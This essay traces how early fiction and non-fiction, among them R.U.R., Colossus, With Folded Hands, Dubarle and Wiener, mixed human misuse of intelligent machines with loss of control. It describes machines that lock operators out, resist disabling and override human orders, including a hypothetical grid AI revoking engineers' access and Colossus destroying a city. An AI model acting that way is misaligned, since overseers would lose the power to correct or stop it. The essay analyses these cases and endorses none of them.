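# How early writing on superintelligence mixed human misuse with loss of machine control, and what came of separating them

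## The two dangers, and three ways a text can mix them

A superintelligence is a machine or other system that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave "superintelligence" much the same meaning, as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on catastrophic risk from AI.

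A superintelligent machine could do great harm either because someone uses it for that purpose or because people can no longer control it. Novelists, mathematicians and engineers described both dangers decades before anyone could build such a machine, often in the same book and sometimes in the same sentence. Researchers began to treat them as separate subjects only around 2016 to 2018, and laboratories and governments now use the distinction to organize much of their safety work. Some of the earlier writers confused the two dangers, while others distinguished them about as sharply as anyone does today, though this judgment depends a good deal on what one counts as confusion.

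### One blackout, told three ways

A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and therefore what could stop it. Misuse and loss of control each outline a different threat model. In misuse, a person or group deliberately directs an AI system to cause harm. In loss of control, an AI system acts against the wishes of the people meant to direct it, and they cannot correct or stop it.

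An invented case illustrates the difference. An electricity company lets an AI system run its part of the national grid, where it forecasts demand, buys power, and opens and closes the breakers. One January evening, four million homes lose power, and the company's engineers find that the system opened the breakers.

Perhaps an employee with a grudge typed the order, and the system carried it out correctly and at once. This is misuse, and the problem is that the system did what it was told. An investigator would want to know who had a password and why the software accepted such a command from anyone.

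Perhaps nobody ordered the system to cut off customers. The developers had trained it to minimize the number of overloaded lines, and it could reach zero by disconnecting everyone. This is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, calls this "goal misspecification", in which the developers' stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind. It also describes "goal misgeneralisation", in which the stated goal is sound but the system learns a different one from its training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

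A system can be misaligned and still be under human control. If the engineers notice the open breakers, switch the grid to manual and restore power in ten minutes, the blackout was an accident, meaning harm from a system behaving in ways nobody intended. "Accident" is a broader term than "loss of control" and also covers a self-driving car crash, which is over when the car stops. The blackout becomes loss of control if the engineers give the stop command and the breakers stay open because the system has already revoked their access.

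In the last version, competition between utilities leads to the collapse. For ten years every utility in the country has raced to automate, and any company that kept a night shift of engineers or spare capacity lost money to those that did not. On the January evening, a dozen AI systems, each working as its owner intended, respond to the same jump in prices by drawing on the same reserve, and the grid collapses. Any one company could have switched off its own system, but that would have made little difference. This is structural risk, harm that comes from incentives and competition rather than from a single misuser or malfunction. Scholars argued for it as a separate category only after the other two were in common use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar pressure. It counts energy grids among the critical environments for AI, and its discussion of deployment warns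 that companies may skimp on safeguards, such as limits on what a system may do, when these are costly or slow to develop.

Official categories divide the risks a little differently. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, in *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, lists the report's three headings as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Loss of control comes under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. This is slightly odd, because a system outside human control may be working very well towards the wrong goal. The systemic heading covers effects on jobs and human autonomy, so it does not match structural risk exactly either.

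A border case arises if the employee orders the system to lock the engineers out. The company has then lost control of its grid to an employee who has full control. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves "loss of control scenario" for systems that come to operate "outside of anyone's control", with no clear way back. By that standard, the lockout qualifies only if the employee cannot stop the system either. If loss of control instead means that the people *meant* to direct the system no longer can, the lockout qualifies either way. Early writers often imagined a tyrant with a thinking machine, and whether humanity has "lost control" in such a story depends on which definition the reader uses.

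### How a text can mix them

The simplest way to mix the dangers is to leave out whose purpose the harm serves. "AI could black out the country" is true of every version above, but nobody could design a safeguard from it. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes a real example from 1966 by a writer named Cade. Cade predicts that a major nation will build a machine of superhuman intelligence and let it decide national policy, because a nation led this way would soon dominate the world. Other nations would then have to hand over their own affairs to "mechanical ministers" or submit to those that had already done so. The process ends in "a dictatorship of an unparalleled type". Cade speaks of "a single supreme central authority" but doesn't say whether this is the winning nation, with the machine as its instrument, or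 the machine itself. People trying to prevent the dictatorship would need to know which, because resisting a conquering state and resisting a runaway computer require quite different plans.

Cade also makes one danger the cause of the other, which is reasonable. National ambition, on this account, drives governments to surrender their judgement to machines. That is a factual claim, and a writer who believes it has to put both dangers in one story. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar link. Someone might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over such systems. Some users might want to free a system they have grown attached to. The report treats misalignment as the more common worry, but it allows that deliberate human action could also lead to a machine no one can stop. In the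 blackout, this would mean that the employee who ordered the lockout discovered the next morning that he could not undo it. An author can still go wrong by moving from the tyrant to the runaway machine without explaining how one leads to the other.

A text can also offer one remedy for both dangers. Samuel Butler, whose 1863 essay opens Muehlhauser's timeline, wanted people to destroy every machine "of every sort", which would also disarm the saboteur. Less drastic shared remedies can be good engineering. A hand-operated breaker that the AI system cannot reach protects the grid from both the employee's order and the misaligned system, and it would have made the crash caused by competition less severe. But some remedies for one danger make the other worse. Training the system to obey its user more reliably helps against misalignment but makes the employee's sabotage easier. An author who proposes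 a single remedy should therefore argue that it works in both cases.

Of these habits, only silence about purpose is plainly a confusion. Asking three questions of every text helps tell them apart: whose purpose does the harm serve, could the person in charge stop it, and what remedy does the author propose? When a text describes the danger vaguely, the remedy is often the best clue. A writer who wants governments to license the owners of powerful machines is afraid of the owners, regardless of what the text says about robots. Fear of the machine itself leads writers to propose that engineers examine its goals.

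### Old texts and new categories

These are present-day questions that an author in 1950 was not trying to answer. Even familiar words can mislead. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all from machine intelligence research or the computer industry, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. Donald Michie of Edinburgh University organised the meeting and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted it. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, reconstructs the discussion from the archives, including an unpublished outline by Cordell Green of Stanford, a participant. Green's list of risks includes "aids for political megalomaniacs", "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

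The Serbelloni group separated its dangers more than forty years before the modern division into misuse, loss of control and structural risk, and its categories only partly match the modern ones. It considered state monitoring and control of access to large databases as remedies against the megalomaniacs, and it wanted more research on programs that could understand other programs to guard against loss of control. The group used "loss of control" to mean that people no longer understand a complicated system, which can happen without the machine pursuing an end of its own or continuing to run when someone tries to stop it. Michie raised takeover separately, in a questionnaire that asked participants whether there was a significant risk of it. Little came of the group's separation of dangers. The participants signed a cautious statement that the field needed more time to develop, and Michie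 tried and failed to arrange a second conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976.

The Serbelloni meeting does not appear in Muehlhauser's timeline, which has thirteen dated entries between 1863 and 1993. Two more important omissions are Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and Eric Drexler, the engineer who made nanotechnology famous. Neither has an entry or appears in the list of references. Both men feared what human users would do with intelligent machines as well as what the machines might do. Muehlhauser called the timeline incomplete, but its stated scope does not explain the gap. It covers significant new ideas about AI as a potential catastrophic risk, and a tyranny that rests on AI would seem to qualify. The timeline does include some human conflict. Its entry for 1966 covers Cade and also *Colossus*, a novel in which the superpowers race to build thinking computers.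 But the entry's heading presents the arms race as something that "could accelerate machine takeover", which makes rivalry between people a contributing cause and machine takeover the main danger.

Muehlhauser then headed the Singularity Institute, which worked to make superintelligence safe, and was writing for readers who shared its concerns. Some of them saw the risk of bias. One commenter complained that the timeline was a "cherry picked set" without sceptics, and Muehlhauser asked in reply who had criticised these ideas before 1993. Under his companion history, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), another reader said they laughed out loud when they saw that the third major heading was the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder.

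Muehlhauser's draft reading list, *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, is broader. It generally includes only works with an extended analysis of AI risk. Among them are Bill Joy's 2000 essay, much of which concerns malicious people, and a book by Hugo de Garis about a war between humans over whether to build godlike machines. The list has four works by Good but still none by Wiener or Drexler.

Others then copied the selection. The wiki article *History of AI Risk Thought*, by pedrochaves and others, is based on Muehlhauser's series and repeats its cast of names, again without those two. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy has kept a copy of Muehlhauser's timeline on its website. Wiener did receive attention elsewhere. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, remarks on how closely his 1960 article resembles the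 forum's own discussions. It quotes him on machines that pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to intervene, but not his warnings about rulers, which he had published ten years earlier. The newsletter Pessimists Archive, in *The Original AI Doomer*, presents him as a forerunner of Yudkowsky and Geoffrey Hinton, which fits only the half of his writing that deals with machines.

Academic history partly follows the same pattern. Burden and colleagues begin with the old fear that people's creations will turn against them, and their account of early ideas runs from Turing through Good to the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, omitting Wiener. They mention Drexler in connection with a much later proposal, for advanced AI in the form of many limited services. They discuss catastrophic misuse near the end of their survey of recent debate, among the sources of risk "beyond misaligned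 AI". This is understandable because their subject is danger on the scale of human extinction, and the megalomaniacs of 1972 need not have aimed for anything that large. Still, a reader would conclude that misuse was a late addition to the subject, and the Serbelloni list is enough to show that it was not.

Powell also has a point of view, arguing that a fixation on human-level machines distracted researchers from nearer harms in 1972 and still does. The archival work nonetheless corrects some errors in insiders' accounts. It shows that the AI pioneer John McCarthy attended the Serbelloni meeting as an expert speaker, although Margaret Boden, a veteran of the field, had written that he refused to join.

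This kind of selection affects which texts seem to blur the two dangers today. Readers who learn the history from the timeline and its descendants see one author after another worrying about machines that take over. When they then open Wiener or Drexler and find governments and generals throughout the argument, they are likely to conclude that these two had not yet grasped the distinction. That may be right in places, but it needs evidence from Wiener's and Drexler's own pages, because the apparent tradition they strayed from is in good part the result of how the list was compiled. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and think a text is clearer than it is. Muehlhauser files Cade under machine takeover, where the passage reads like a clear early statement of that danger, although Cade never says who the dictator is.

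## Science fiction: robots and computers built for masters, then beyond them

In Samuel Butler's 1863 essay, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, machines take over without rebelling. People build their own successors, improve them a little every day and give them the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will one day put the machines in charge. Butler returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has banned machinery for fear of it. Norbert Wiener later read the book as a story of machines that conquer mankind by using people as their working parts. Nobody in Butler's account means any harm, so the nearest present-day category is structural risk. His call to destroy every machine fits that category because the danger doesn't come from a particular owner or a faulty machine.

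Writers of the next century gave their machines owners who usually wanted money or feared a rival. The plots show how such motives could produce a machine that no owner can stop.

### Rossum's factory

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 and published in English in 1923, introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial people of flesh and bone, strong and clever but without wishes of their own. They fall well short of superintelligence. They kill everyone on earth except one builder, and they win because they vastly outnumber people and know how to shoot. A year later they still cannot work out how to make more robots, and one of them explains that they can do anything human beings show them.

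Without the pressure of profit, there would be only a few robots in a laboratory, too few to revolt. Young Rossum, an engineer, sets out to make the cheapest possible worker and leaves out whatever does not help with the work, including the capacity to feel happy. When the play opens, his company sells a robot for $150, clothes included, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier. It costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run and replaces two and a half workmen. Busman, the business manager, predicts that factories without robots will "go pop like chestnuts". A manufacturer can therefore buy them to stay in business, without wishing anyone harm. Even Domin, the general manager, says he cares nothing for dividends and wants to free humanity from drudgery.

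The robots become weapons through human misuse. In the ten years between the first two acts, American workers smash the robots that have replaced them, other people arm the robots against the workers, and governments begin buying robots as soldiers. Domin's wife, Helena, reads in a newspaper that robot troops have killed more than 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, "evidently at the order of their commander", as she puts it. In Madrid, robot infantry fire on a crowd during a rebellion. The robots are doing what their owners want. Helena excuses the company by saying that it cannot know what a customer wants robots for and must fill the order, so the profit motive contributes directly to the misuse.

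If governments had never armed the robots, the rebels would have had to fight without weapons or training, and they would have had no human example to follow. When the surviving builder, Alquist, asks why they destroyed mankind, their leader Radius replies that slaughter and domination are necessary "if you would be human beings".

The robots' will to rebel has a separate origin. Helena begs Dr Gall, the head of physiology, to give the robots souls, hoping that if they were more like people they would understand people better. Three years before the revolt, he secretly makes a few hundred of them more irritable. Gall admits that he had to reckon with the possible consequences. Today this would be called misalignment caused by a kind intention. Without Gall's change, the robots might have stayed obedient to whoever bought them, although a few had always had fits of defiance. The company's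 rule was to send those robots to the stamping mill. When Radius has such a fit and tells Helena that he wants to be master over people, she has him spared.

Loss of control comes last, when the robots seize weapons, telegraphs, railways and ships. The managers believe they still have one decisive advantage, because the robots wear out after about twenty years and only the company has the formula for making new ones. Domin expects to dictate terms within a month, but then he learns that Helena burned both copies that morning because she wanted the factory to close. If she hadn't, the managers might have bargained for their lives and perhaps more.

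While they wait for the end, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall blames his experiment, and also old Europe for teaching robots to fight. Busman replies that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, one in every million, and blames instead the total number, which must be in the hundreds of millions. He adds that the company could not have made fewer, because "it's the demand that controls the output". Alquist blames profit, progress and everyone in the room. Čapek does not settle the argument, although each explanation calls for a different remedy, such as supervising Gall's laboratory, limiting production or disarming the robots.

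Domin announces his own remedy before he knows how bad things are. Each country will have a factory making robots of its own colour and language, and people will teach them to hate the robots of other countries. That might prevent another united revolt, but it would also give every government an army ready for war.

Births have stopped even before the revolt because, as Gall half-mystically explains it, so many robots have made people superfluous. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse, governments want more robots for their armies, and nobody dares to propose a halt. On this account, profit and military rivalry would have ended the species anyway, and the revolt only makes this happen sooner.

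In *Robot Makes Free*, Nemenyi connects the military side of the play to the First World War. In "The System", a 1911 story that Čapek wrote with his brother Josef, a boss turns his workers into machines by removing their souls. Between that story and the play, states turned millions of men into killing machines. Nemenyi also disputes a reading by Louis Chude-Sokei, who sees in the robots an imperial society's fear of slave rebellion. Nemenyi argues that if this were right, Čapek would have made the humans morally better than the robots. The text supports Nemenyi here, since human commanders order the worst things the robots do before the revolt.

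### Colossus and Cade's dilemma

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the main motive for building the machine is military rivalry, rather than commerce as in *R.U.R.* The United States of North America builds a computer to run its nuclear weapons, expecting an unemotional and impregnable machine to make war less likely. In the opening chapter, which BingeBooks reprints, the designer, Charles Forbin, reports that Colossus is ready and then tries to slow the President down. He recalls an insecticide that killed the red mite's natural enemies, so that mites overran parts of the Midwest. People could at least withdraw the insecticide, he says, but with Colossus "there is no way of walking back". The President is eager to pass on the burden of decisions that affect millions of lives, and Forbin suspects he cares only about the power the machine gives him and his country.

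The government deliberately gives up its ability to intervene in Colossus before the machine has done anything wrong. Afterwards, in words quoted by Kirkus Reviews, "no human being can touch Colossus". Forbin's team had even left the final inspection to the machine: once the engineers could find no more faults, Colossus checked itself for three days and nights and declared itself satisfied.

Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. Both governments agree, but they become alarmed at how fast the computers are learning from each other and cut the connection. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and both refuse to intercept the missiles until the governments restore the connection. When engineers later try to disable the warheads during routine maintenance, Colossus finds out and destroys Los Angeles, and by the end of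 the book it rules the world.

Misuse is almost absent, because nobody orders Colossus to attack. But the project rests on a threat to kill millions. The machine's owners built the weapon to use on each other, and it turns the weapon on them. Without the arms race, the government would have had little reason to connect a computer to the missiles or to make it unstoppable. If the government had kept an off switch, the President could have used it when Colossus first asked for a line to Moscow. If Colossus had shown no initiative, the world would still have had a deterrent that nobody could recall, which is alarming, though such a machine would at least wait for an enemy to strike first. Jones seems to have held politicians chiefly responsible. When a colleague suggests that scientists should be banned from reading *Frankenstein*, Forbin answers that it should be required reading for everyone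 else, as Paul Dellinger (2019) recounts in *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*.

Critics of the 1970 film version disagree about why the machine turns on people. Strange Horizons quotes its announcement that it was built to prevent war and has now done so, which makes the takeover a literal reading of its instructions. SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* describes a computer that "develops ambitions of its own". A better statement of the goal might have saved the machine's owners under the first reading, but not under the second.

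Cade's non-fiction forecast of the same year begins with the same rivalry but involves no rebellion. He predicted that nations would hand policy to machines or submit to nations that had. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the dilemma behind this forecast. A government that restricted the information its machine received would get worse decisions, but one that restricted nothing would in effect give the machine control of the nation. A cautious government might prefer not to build one, but Cade thought the prize would tempt someone to do it, "if not in the Western world, then elsewhere".

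Cade's argument is not quite the same as Jones's, although Muehlhauser writes that Cade "argued the same thing." Jones's leaders lose control in a crisis, when they try to take back what they have given away, whereas Cade's leaders could take it back at any time but would then fall behind. Cade's argument therefore works only if falling behind would be ruinous. A government that kept a human veto over its machine would decide more slowly and perhaps less well, but Cade, at least in the passage Muehlhauser quotes, asserts without argument that machine-led rivals would overtake it. If he was wrong, his dilemma is much milder than it looks.

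### The humanoids keep their rule

Almost twenty years before *Colossus*, Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947) described a takeover without an arms race or a tyrant. His humanoids exist "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm", and they can do any job faultlessly. But people can hurt themselves in almost any activity, so the humanoids take over every decision that might end badly. They operate on the brains of people who object. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* notes that this removes both the impulse to rebel and the memory of having rebelled. The humanoids' inventor tries to stop them but fails.

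This is loss of control by the strictest definition, since nobody can correct the machines. Yet they never break their rule, even though they routinely refuse individual orders, because the rule puts guarding people above obeying them. Troynovant compares it with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which state the same priority explicitly. Asimov's robots must obey people unless an order would let a human being come to harm. A robot that understood "harm" as broadly as the humanoids do could keep all three laws and still run everyone's life.

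*AI Risk & Opportunity* classes the story as an early case of "perverse instantiation", Bostrom's later term for a machine that fulfils its stated goal in a way its makers never wanted. According to a short catalogue entry, azurecurve's *The Humanoid Touch*, Williamson wrote after the atomic bombings of Japan, worried that things people had invented "with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences in the long run". His characters needed an inventor who had written a different rule or kept the power to change it. An arms treaty or a law against selling robots to dictators would not have helped them.

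### Confusion or drama

There is little evidence that Čapek or Jones mixed the dangers because they confused them. Čapek has different characters argue for the competing explanations, which he could hardly have done without telling them apart. Jones has Forbin explain, before anyone switches Colossus on, what the government is about to give up.

These writers probably combined human misuse with loss of machine control because they believed that trouble would start when people gave machines dangerous powers in pursuit of profit or advantage over a rival. Drama explains part of the mixture, since a play needs characters who make decisions and regret them, which robots without wishes cannot do. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* reports that when Shaw, Chesterton and others discussed the play in London, Čapek objected to all the attention they gave the robots and said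 he was "much more interested in men". But drama does not require a human culprit, as Williamson's story shows, and Cade, who was writing without a plot, combined national ambition with surrender to a machine just as Jones did.

The needs of drama weaken these accounts at the point where the machines turn on their masters. A synopsis printed with *R.U.R.* explains that Gall's few hundred altered robots supplied the ringleaders, but not why a million unaltered robots would follow each one. When Domin reads the robots' manifesto, he asks who taught them such phrases, and nobody answers. Colossus calculates faster than its designers expected, but the story explains little about how it then comes to have plans. Theatregoers and novel readers will accept this because they came for a revolt, but engineers trying to prevent one would need to know what changed inside the machine and whether anyone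 could have noticed in time. The stories offer very little on either question.

### What readers made of the stories

The Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal (2019) surveyed a much wider sample, 300 works of fiction and non-fiction, for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs, with control linking each hope to its parallel fear.

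| Hope | Parallel fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

The last pair fits the governments in *R.U.R.* well, since they buy robots to gain power over others and the robots turn on them. The pair fits Williamson less well, because his humanoids promise ease and leave people with nothing to do. *R.U.R.* also belongs under ease and obsolescence, because Domin hopes to abolish toil and the result is a childless world.

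The scheme is awkward for anyone interested in misuse because it lists dominance only as a hope, from the point of view of the machine's owner. None of the four fears is of being harmed by another person's obedient machine. Yet the crowd in Madrid had reason to fear other people's power over them, and they died before any robot uprising. A reader who took the list as a guide to what people have dreaded about AI would find loss of control among the fears but would have to infer misuse from the hope of dominance.

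It is harder to establish whether such stories change what people think or do about AI. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* argues that imagined machines can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate AI, even when they are far from the real technology. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that apocalyptic stories may undermine public confidence in useful applications, but that they also let people examine a scenario, then dismiss it if the fear is unfounded or take it more seriously if it is not. Both claims are plausible, but testing them would require comparing the views of people who had and had not encountered a particular story, and neither paper bases its argument on such a comparison.

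Scientists and engineers have mentioned fictional robots many times in AI research articles, most often in a utopian context, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia article *artificial intelligence in fiction*. This is slight evidence against the idea that frightening stories dominate researchers' thinking, though a passing mention is a weak sign of influence either way.

People concerned with catastrophic risk have taken fiction more seriously. Four of the thirteen entries in *AI Risk & Opportunity* are based wholly or partly on a story, play or novel. One of these works is Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), in which a program spreads itself between computers, improves its own intelligence and fakes its death to gather power unnoticed. Muehlhauser credits Ryan with several ideas that theorists later named, though they may have reached those ideas without his influence.

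In Muehlhauser's one-sentence entry on *R.U.R.*, the robots "grow in power and intelligence" and destroy the human race. He leaves out the company, its customers and the robot armies, so a reader who knew the play only from this summary would take it for a pure story of machine takeover.

Wiener drew attention to the human side that Muehlhauser's entry leaves out. On 5 May 1950 he gave a prologue to a performance of *R.U.R.* by the drama society of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to Nemenyi, he told the audience that the aeroplane factory of the future would need two dozen assembly-line robots and one human being, a "taping expert", to tell the machine what to do.

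## Wiener and Good, 1950 to 1970: from rulers with machines to machines without rulers

Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican theologian and keen logician, imagined people using a machine to run a country sixteen months before Wiener's prologue to *R.U.R.*, in which a "taping expert" told robots how to build aeroplanes. Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, the book in which Wiener set out a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. *Le Monde* printed the review on 28 December 1948, nine weeks after the book came out, under the headline "Vers la machine à gouverner" ("Towards the machine for governing"). Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that hardly anything that deserved to be called a computer existed then, and certainly nothing in France.

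### Dubarle's machine for governing

The article, reprinted in French in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), bases its argument on two devices. An anti-aircraft predictor calculates where a plane will most probably be a moment later from its type, its route so far and the fact that the pilot knows he is under fire. A chess machine, which Dubarle thought engineers could build without much trouble, picks its move by looking several moves ahead. A state with a machine that did both could collect figures on production and markets, allow for average human psychology, and work out what people would probably do next and which measure would suit the state best. Human affairs allow only probable answers, but anti-aircraft predictors worked even though their answers were only probable too.

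Dubarle then borrowed from John von Neumann's game theory, the mathematics of players who each choose a strategy with the others' choices in mind. He compared politics to a game with many players, a mass of data and incomplete rules. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every part of this game and the only one able to coordinate all the separate decisions. The state could then leave everyone else a choice between almost immediate ruin and cooperation with its plan. For example, if a grain merchant hoped to hold back stock, the government could foresee this and time its own sales to bankrupt him, without needing the police.

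Dubarle thought human affairs were hard to predict because the players keep changing the rules. People react to events, sometimes quickly. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to foresee Truman's election. As far as he could judge, only two conditions would make human affairs stable enough to predict. Either most people are ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, and perhaps to keep them ignorant, or people are willing to leave their decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. Dubarle called this a hard lesson of cold mathematics, but he offered no calculation to show that these are the only possibilities. A government can predict which side of the road people will drive on tomorrow, and drivers keep to that side because it suits them, not because they are ignorant or have left the decision to a leader.

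In both of Dubarle's conditions, some people rule others with the machine's help. The outcome he feared was a world state that used deliberate injustice to secure the "statistical happiness of the masses". In his account, the machine works properly and obeys its users. Triclot paraphrases it as a supercomputer that is always right and that nobody can escape once it is running, which brings the machine closer to ruling than Dubarle did. The English translation that Wiener printed also turns the ruling group into something more like a tyrant, because it replaces the French text's informed players, who exploit the masses, with "a skilled player".

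By September 1950 Dubarle himself saw less urgency, writing in the journal *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had scarcely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. In the same issue, the journal's editor, Albert Béguin, drew on Dubarle's original article to attack technocrats. In France the phrase "machine for governing" remained associated with the people who controlled the machine. Lucien Kalfon returned to it in a 1980 *Le Monde* article, also reprinted by Pièces et main d'œuvre, in which he wrote that machines for governing make their owners more effective without making them wiser.

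### Wiener's reply

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) quoted Dubarle at length and then argued that the machine for governing was "far too crude and imperfect" to gain "autonomous control over humanity". He thought the real danger was that a person or group would use such machines, "though helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. Political leaders might also do without machines and rule by techniques as narrow and indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. Wiener therefore set aside what people now call loss of control and pointed to misuse, separating the two dangers more clearly than most later writers have.

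These quotations follow the revised edition of 1954. In his introduction to a 1989 reprint, Steve Heims says that the revision left several chapters essentially the same but toned down some blunt comments. He finds it unsurprising that a publisher in the McCarthy years preferred a focus other than the misuse of technology. Wiener certainly added to the chapter on Dubarle, which mentions devices built since the first edition and "the developments of the 1950s", so the sentence about rulers may have read a little differently in 1950. His opinion was no weaker then, as one stated purpose of the first edition was to warn against the "purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines. He had already written in *Cybernetics* that his field was adding to the concentration of power, and that there was only "a very slight hope" that its benefits would outweigh this.

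Wiener thought something like Dubarle's machine was already at work. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories had suggested that a chess-playing machine might be a first step towards one that evaluated military situations, and government agencies were applying game theory to the Cold War. Each side had a mechanical technique in the hands of what Wiener called a "machine-like group of men", though neither had a single machine that made policy. At the end of the chapter, he extended this idea to bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations, which he described as "machines of flesh and blood". He argued that people who serve in them as cogs and levers are parts of a machine, whatever they are made of.

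In the same few pages, Wiener used two old stories to give a different warning, about two kinds of decision-making machine. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. A machine that cannot learn will be as literal as the paw. A machine that can learn is like the djinnee that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owner would have made, or even ones he could accept. Earlier in the chapter, Wiener explained that an engineer might guard against this by building a rule into the machine as a "constraint", which learning cannot alter, rather than a "preference", which it can. If the rules of chess are not constraints, a learning chess machine "may change without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely.

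Four pages after denying that the machine could take control, Wiener wrote that a machine might make decisions its owner would hate. The two statements are compatible because, in his account, somebody hands the djinnee a decision in order to escape responsibility for making it. This differs from both the tyrant's misuse and a takeover.

Wiener was less careful about remedies. He complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", a clear idea of what their purposes should be. This is sound advice for the father in "The Monkey's Paw", but it does little about a group that wants to dominate the rest of the human race, because that group may know exactly what it wants. Wiener's "we" includes the ruler, the engineer and the public, so when he ends by insisting that we ask the right questions, he no longer singles out the people he had described as the real danger. Dubarle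 proposed that the teams building these machines recruit anthropologists and a philosopher. Wiener endorsed the idea, but it has the same weakness. His own conduct was better suited to the problem. According to Heims, he openly refused to do any more work connected with the military and avoided government or corporate money that might compromise him.

### Checkers, war games and bottles

In a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, Wiener argued that many people felt too safe because they believed a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it, and so must always remain under their control. He rejected this belief outright in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the version of the lecture that *Science* published the following May. His main evidence was a checkers (draughts) program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM.

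At each turn, such a program scores every legal move by multiplying the pieces gained or lost, the freedom to move and the command of the board each by a weight, then adding the results. If the weights never change, an opponent can keep using any trick that works. A learning program keeps a record of past games and stops from time to time to find the weights that best separate wins from losses. In his 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener gives the example of a program that changes its weights for command, mobility and number of pieces from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat the man who wrote it. Wiener concluded that the makers of such machines lose "completely effective control" of them.

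Samuel could no longer foresee the program's moves, but he could still have switched it off in the middle of a game, and its only goal was the one he had given it, to win. He had lost control only in the Serbelloni group's sense, a failure of understanding. Wiener later added that Samuel was no expert at checkers and that he learned to beat the program again with some instruction and practice.

The war game is a more serious example. Wiener thought it quite likely that governments would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine needs experience, but enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably leave nobody alive to program it. Its makers must therefore train it on war games, and someone has to write the scoring rules. If these rules do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points and sacrifices everything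 else, including "national survival". In 1964 Wiener added that the machine might exterminate its own side unless the programmer had written survival into the definition of victory. Rivalry gives governments a reason to build such a machine, but neither side wants the disaster it could cause.

Wiener's third example is a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched off the machines at any time in those six months, but he didn't know he needed to. Wiener compared this kind of failure to ataxia, in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he has no sense of where his limbs are. Human control works by feedback, which requires information as well as the power to act.

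The bottle factory is a rather weak illustration of the article's theme, machines that outrun people, because six months is plenty of time for a foreman to look in the warehouse. Wiener's passing remark about a car that hits a wall before the driver can react makes the point about speed much better. The factory does show that an owner can have complete authority over a machine and still fail to correct it. This counts as loss of control only if "cannot stop it" includes not knowing that one should; otherwise it is an accident.

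Wiener also made a more general argument by comparing machines to slaves. A master wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and completely obedient, but Wiener said that complete intelligence and complete obedience "do not go together". He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in Rome had ended up directing duller masters. As machines worked at a higher and higher level, he wrote, the catastrophe Butler had foreseen came "nearer and nearer". But the Greek slaves had wishes, and the checkers program has nothing like them. The argument is stronger if it doesn't depend on wishes, because a master who relies on advice he can't check has in practice given up the decision, even if his adviser wants nothing.

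### Whether Wiener changed his mind

In the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener told readers not to take Butler's foresight too seriously, because nobody in Butler's time could understand automata and Butler's statements were figures of speech. By 1960 Wiener appears to have reversed his view, treating Butler as a forecaster and scolding those who contradicted him.

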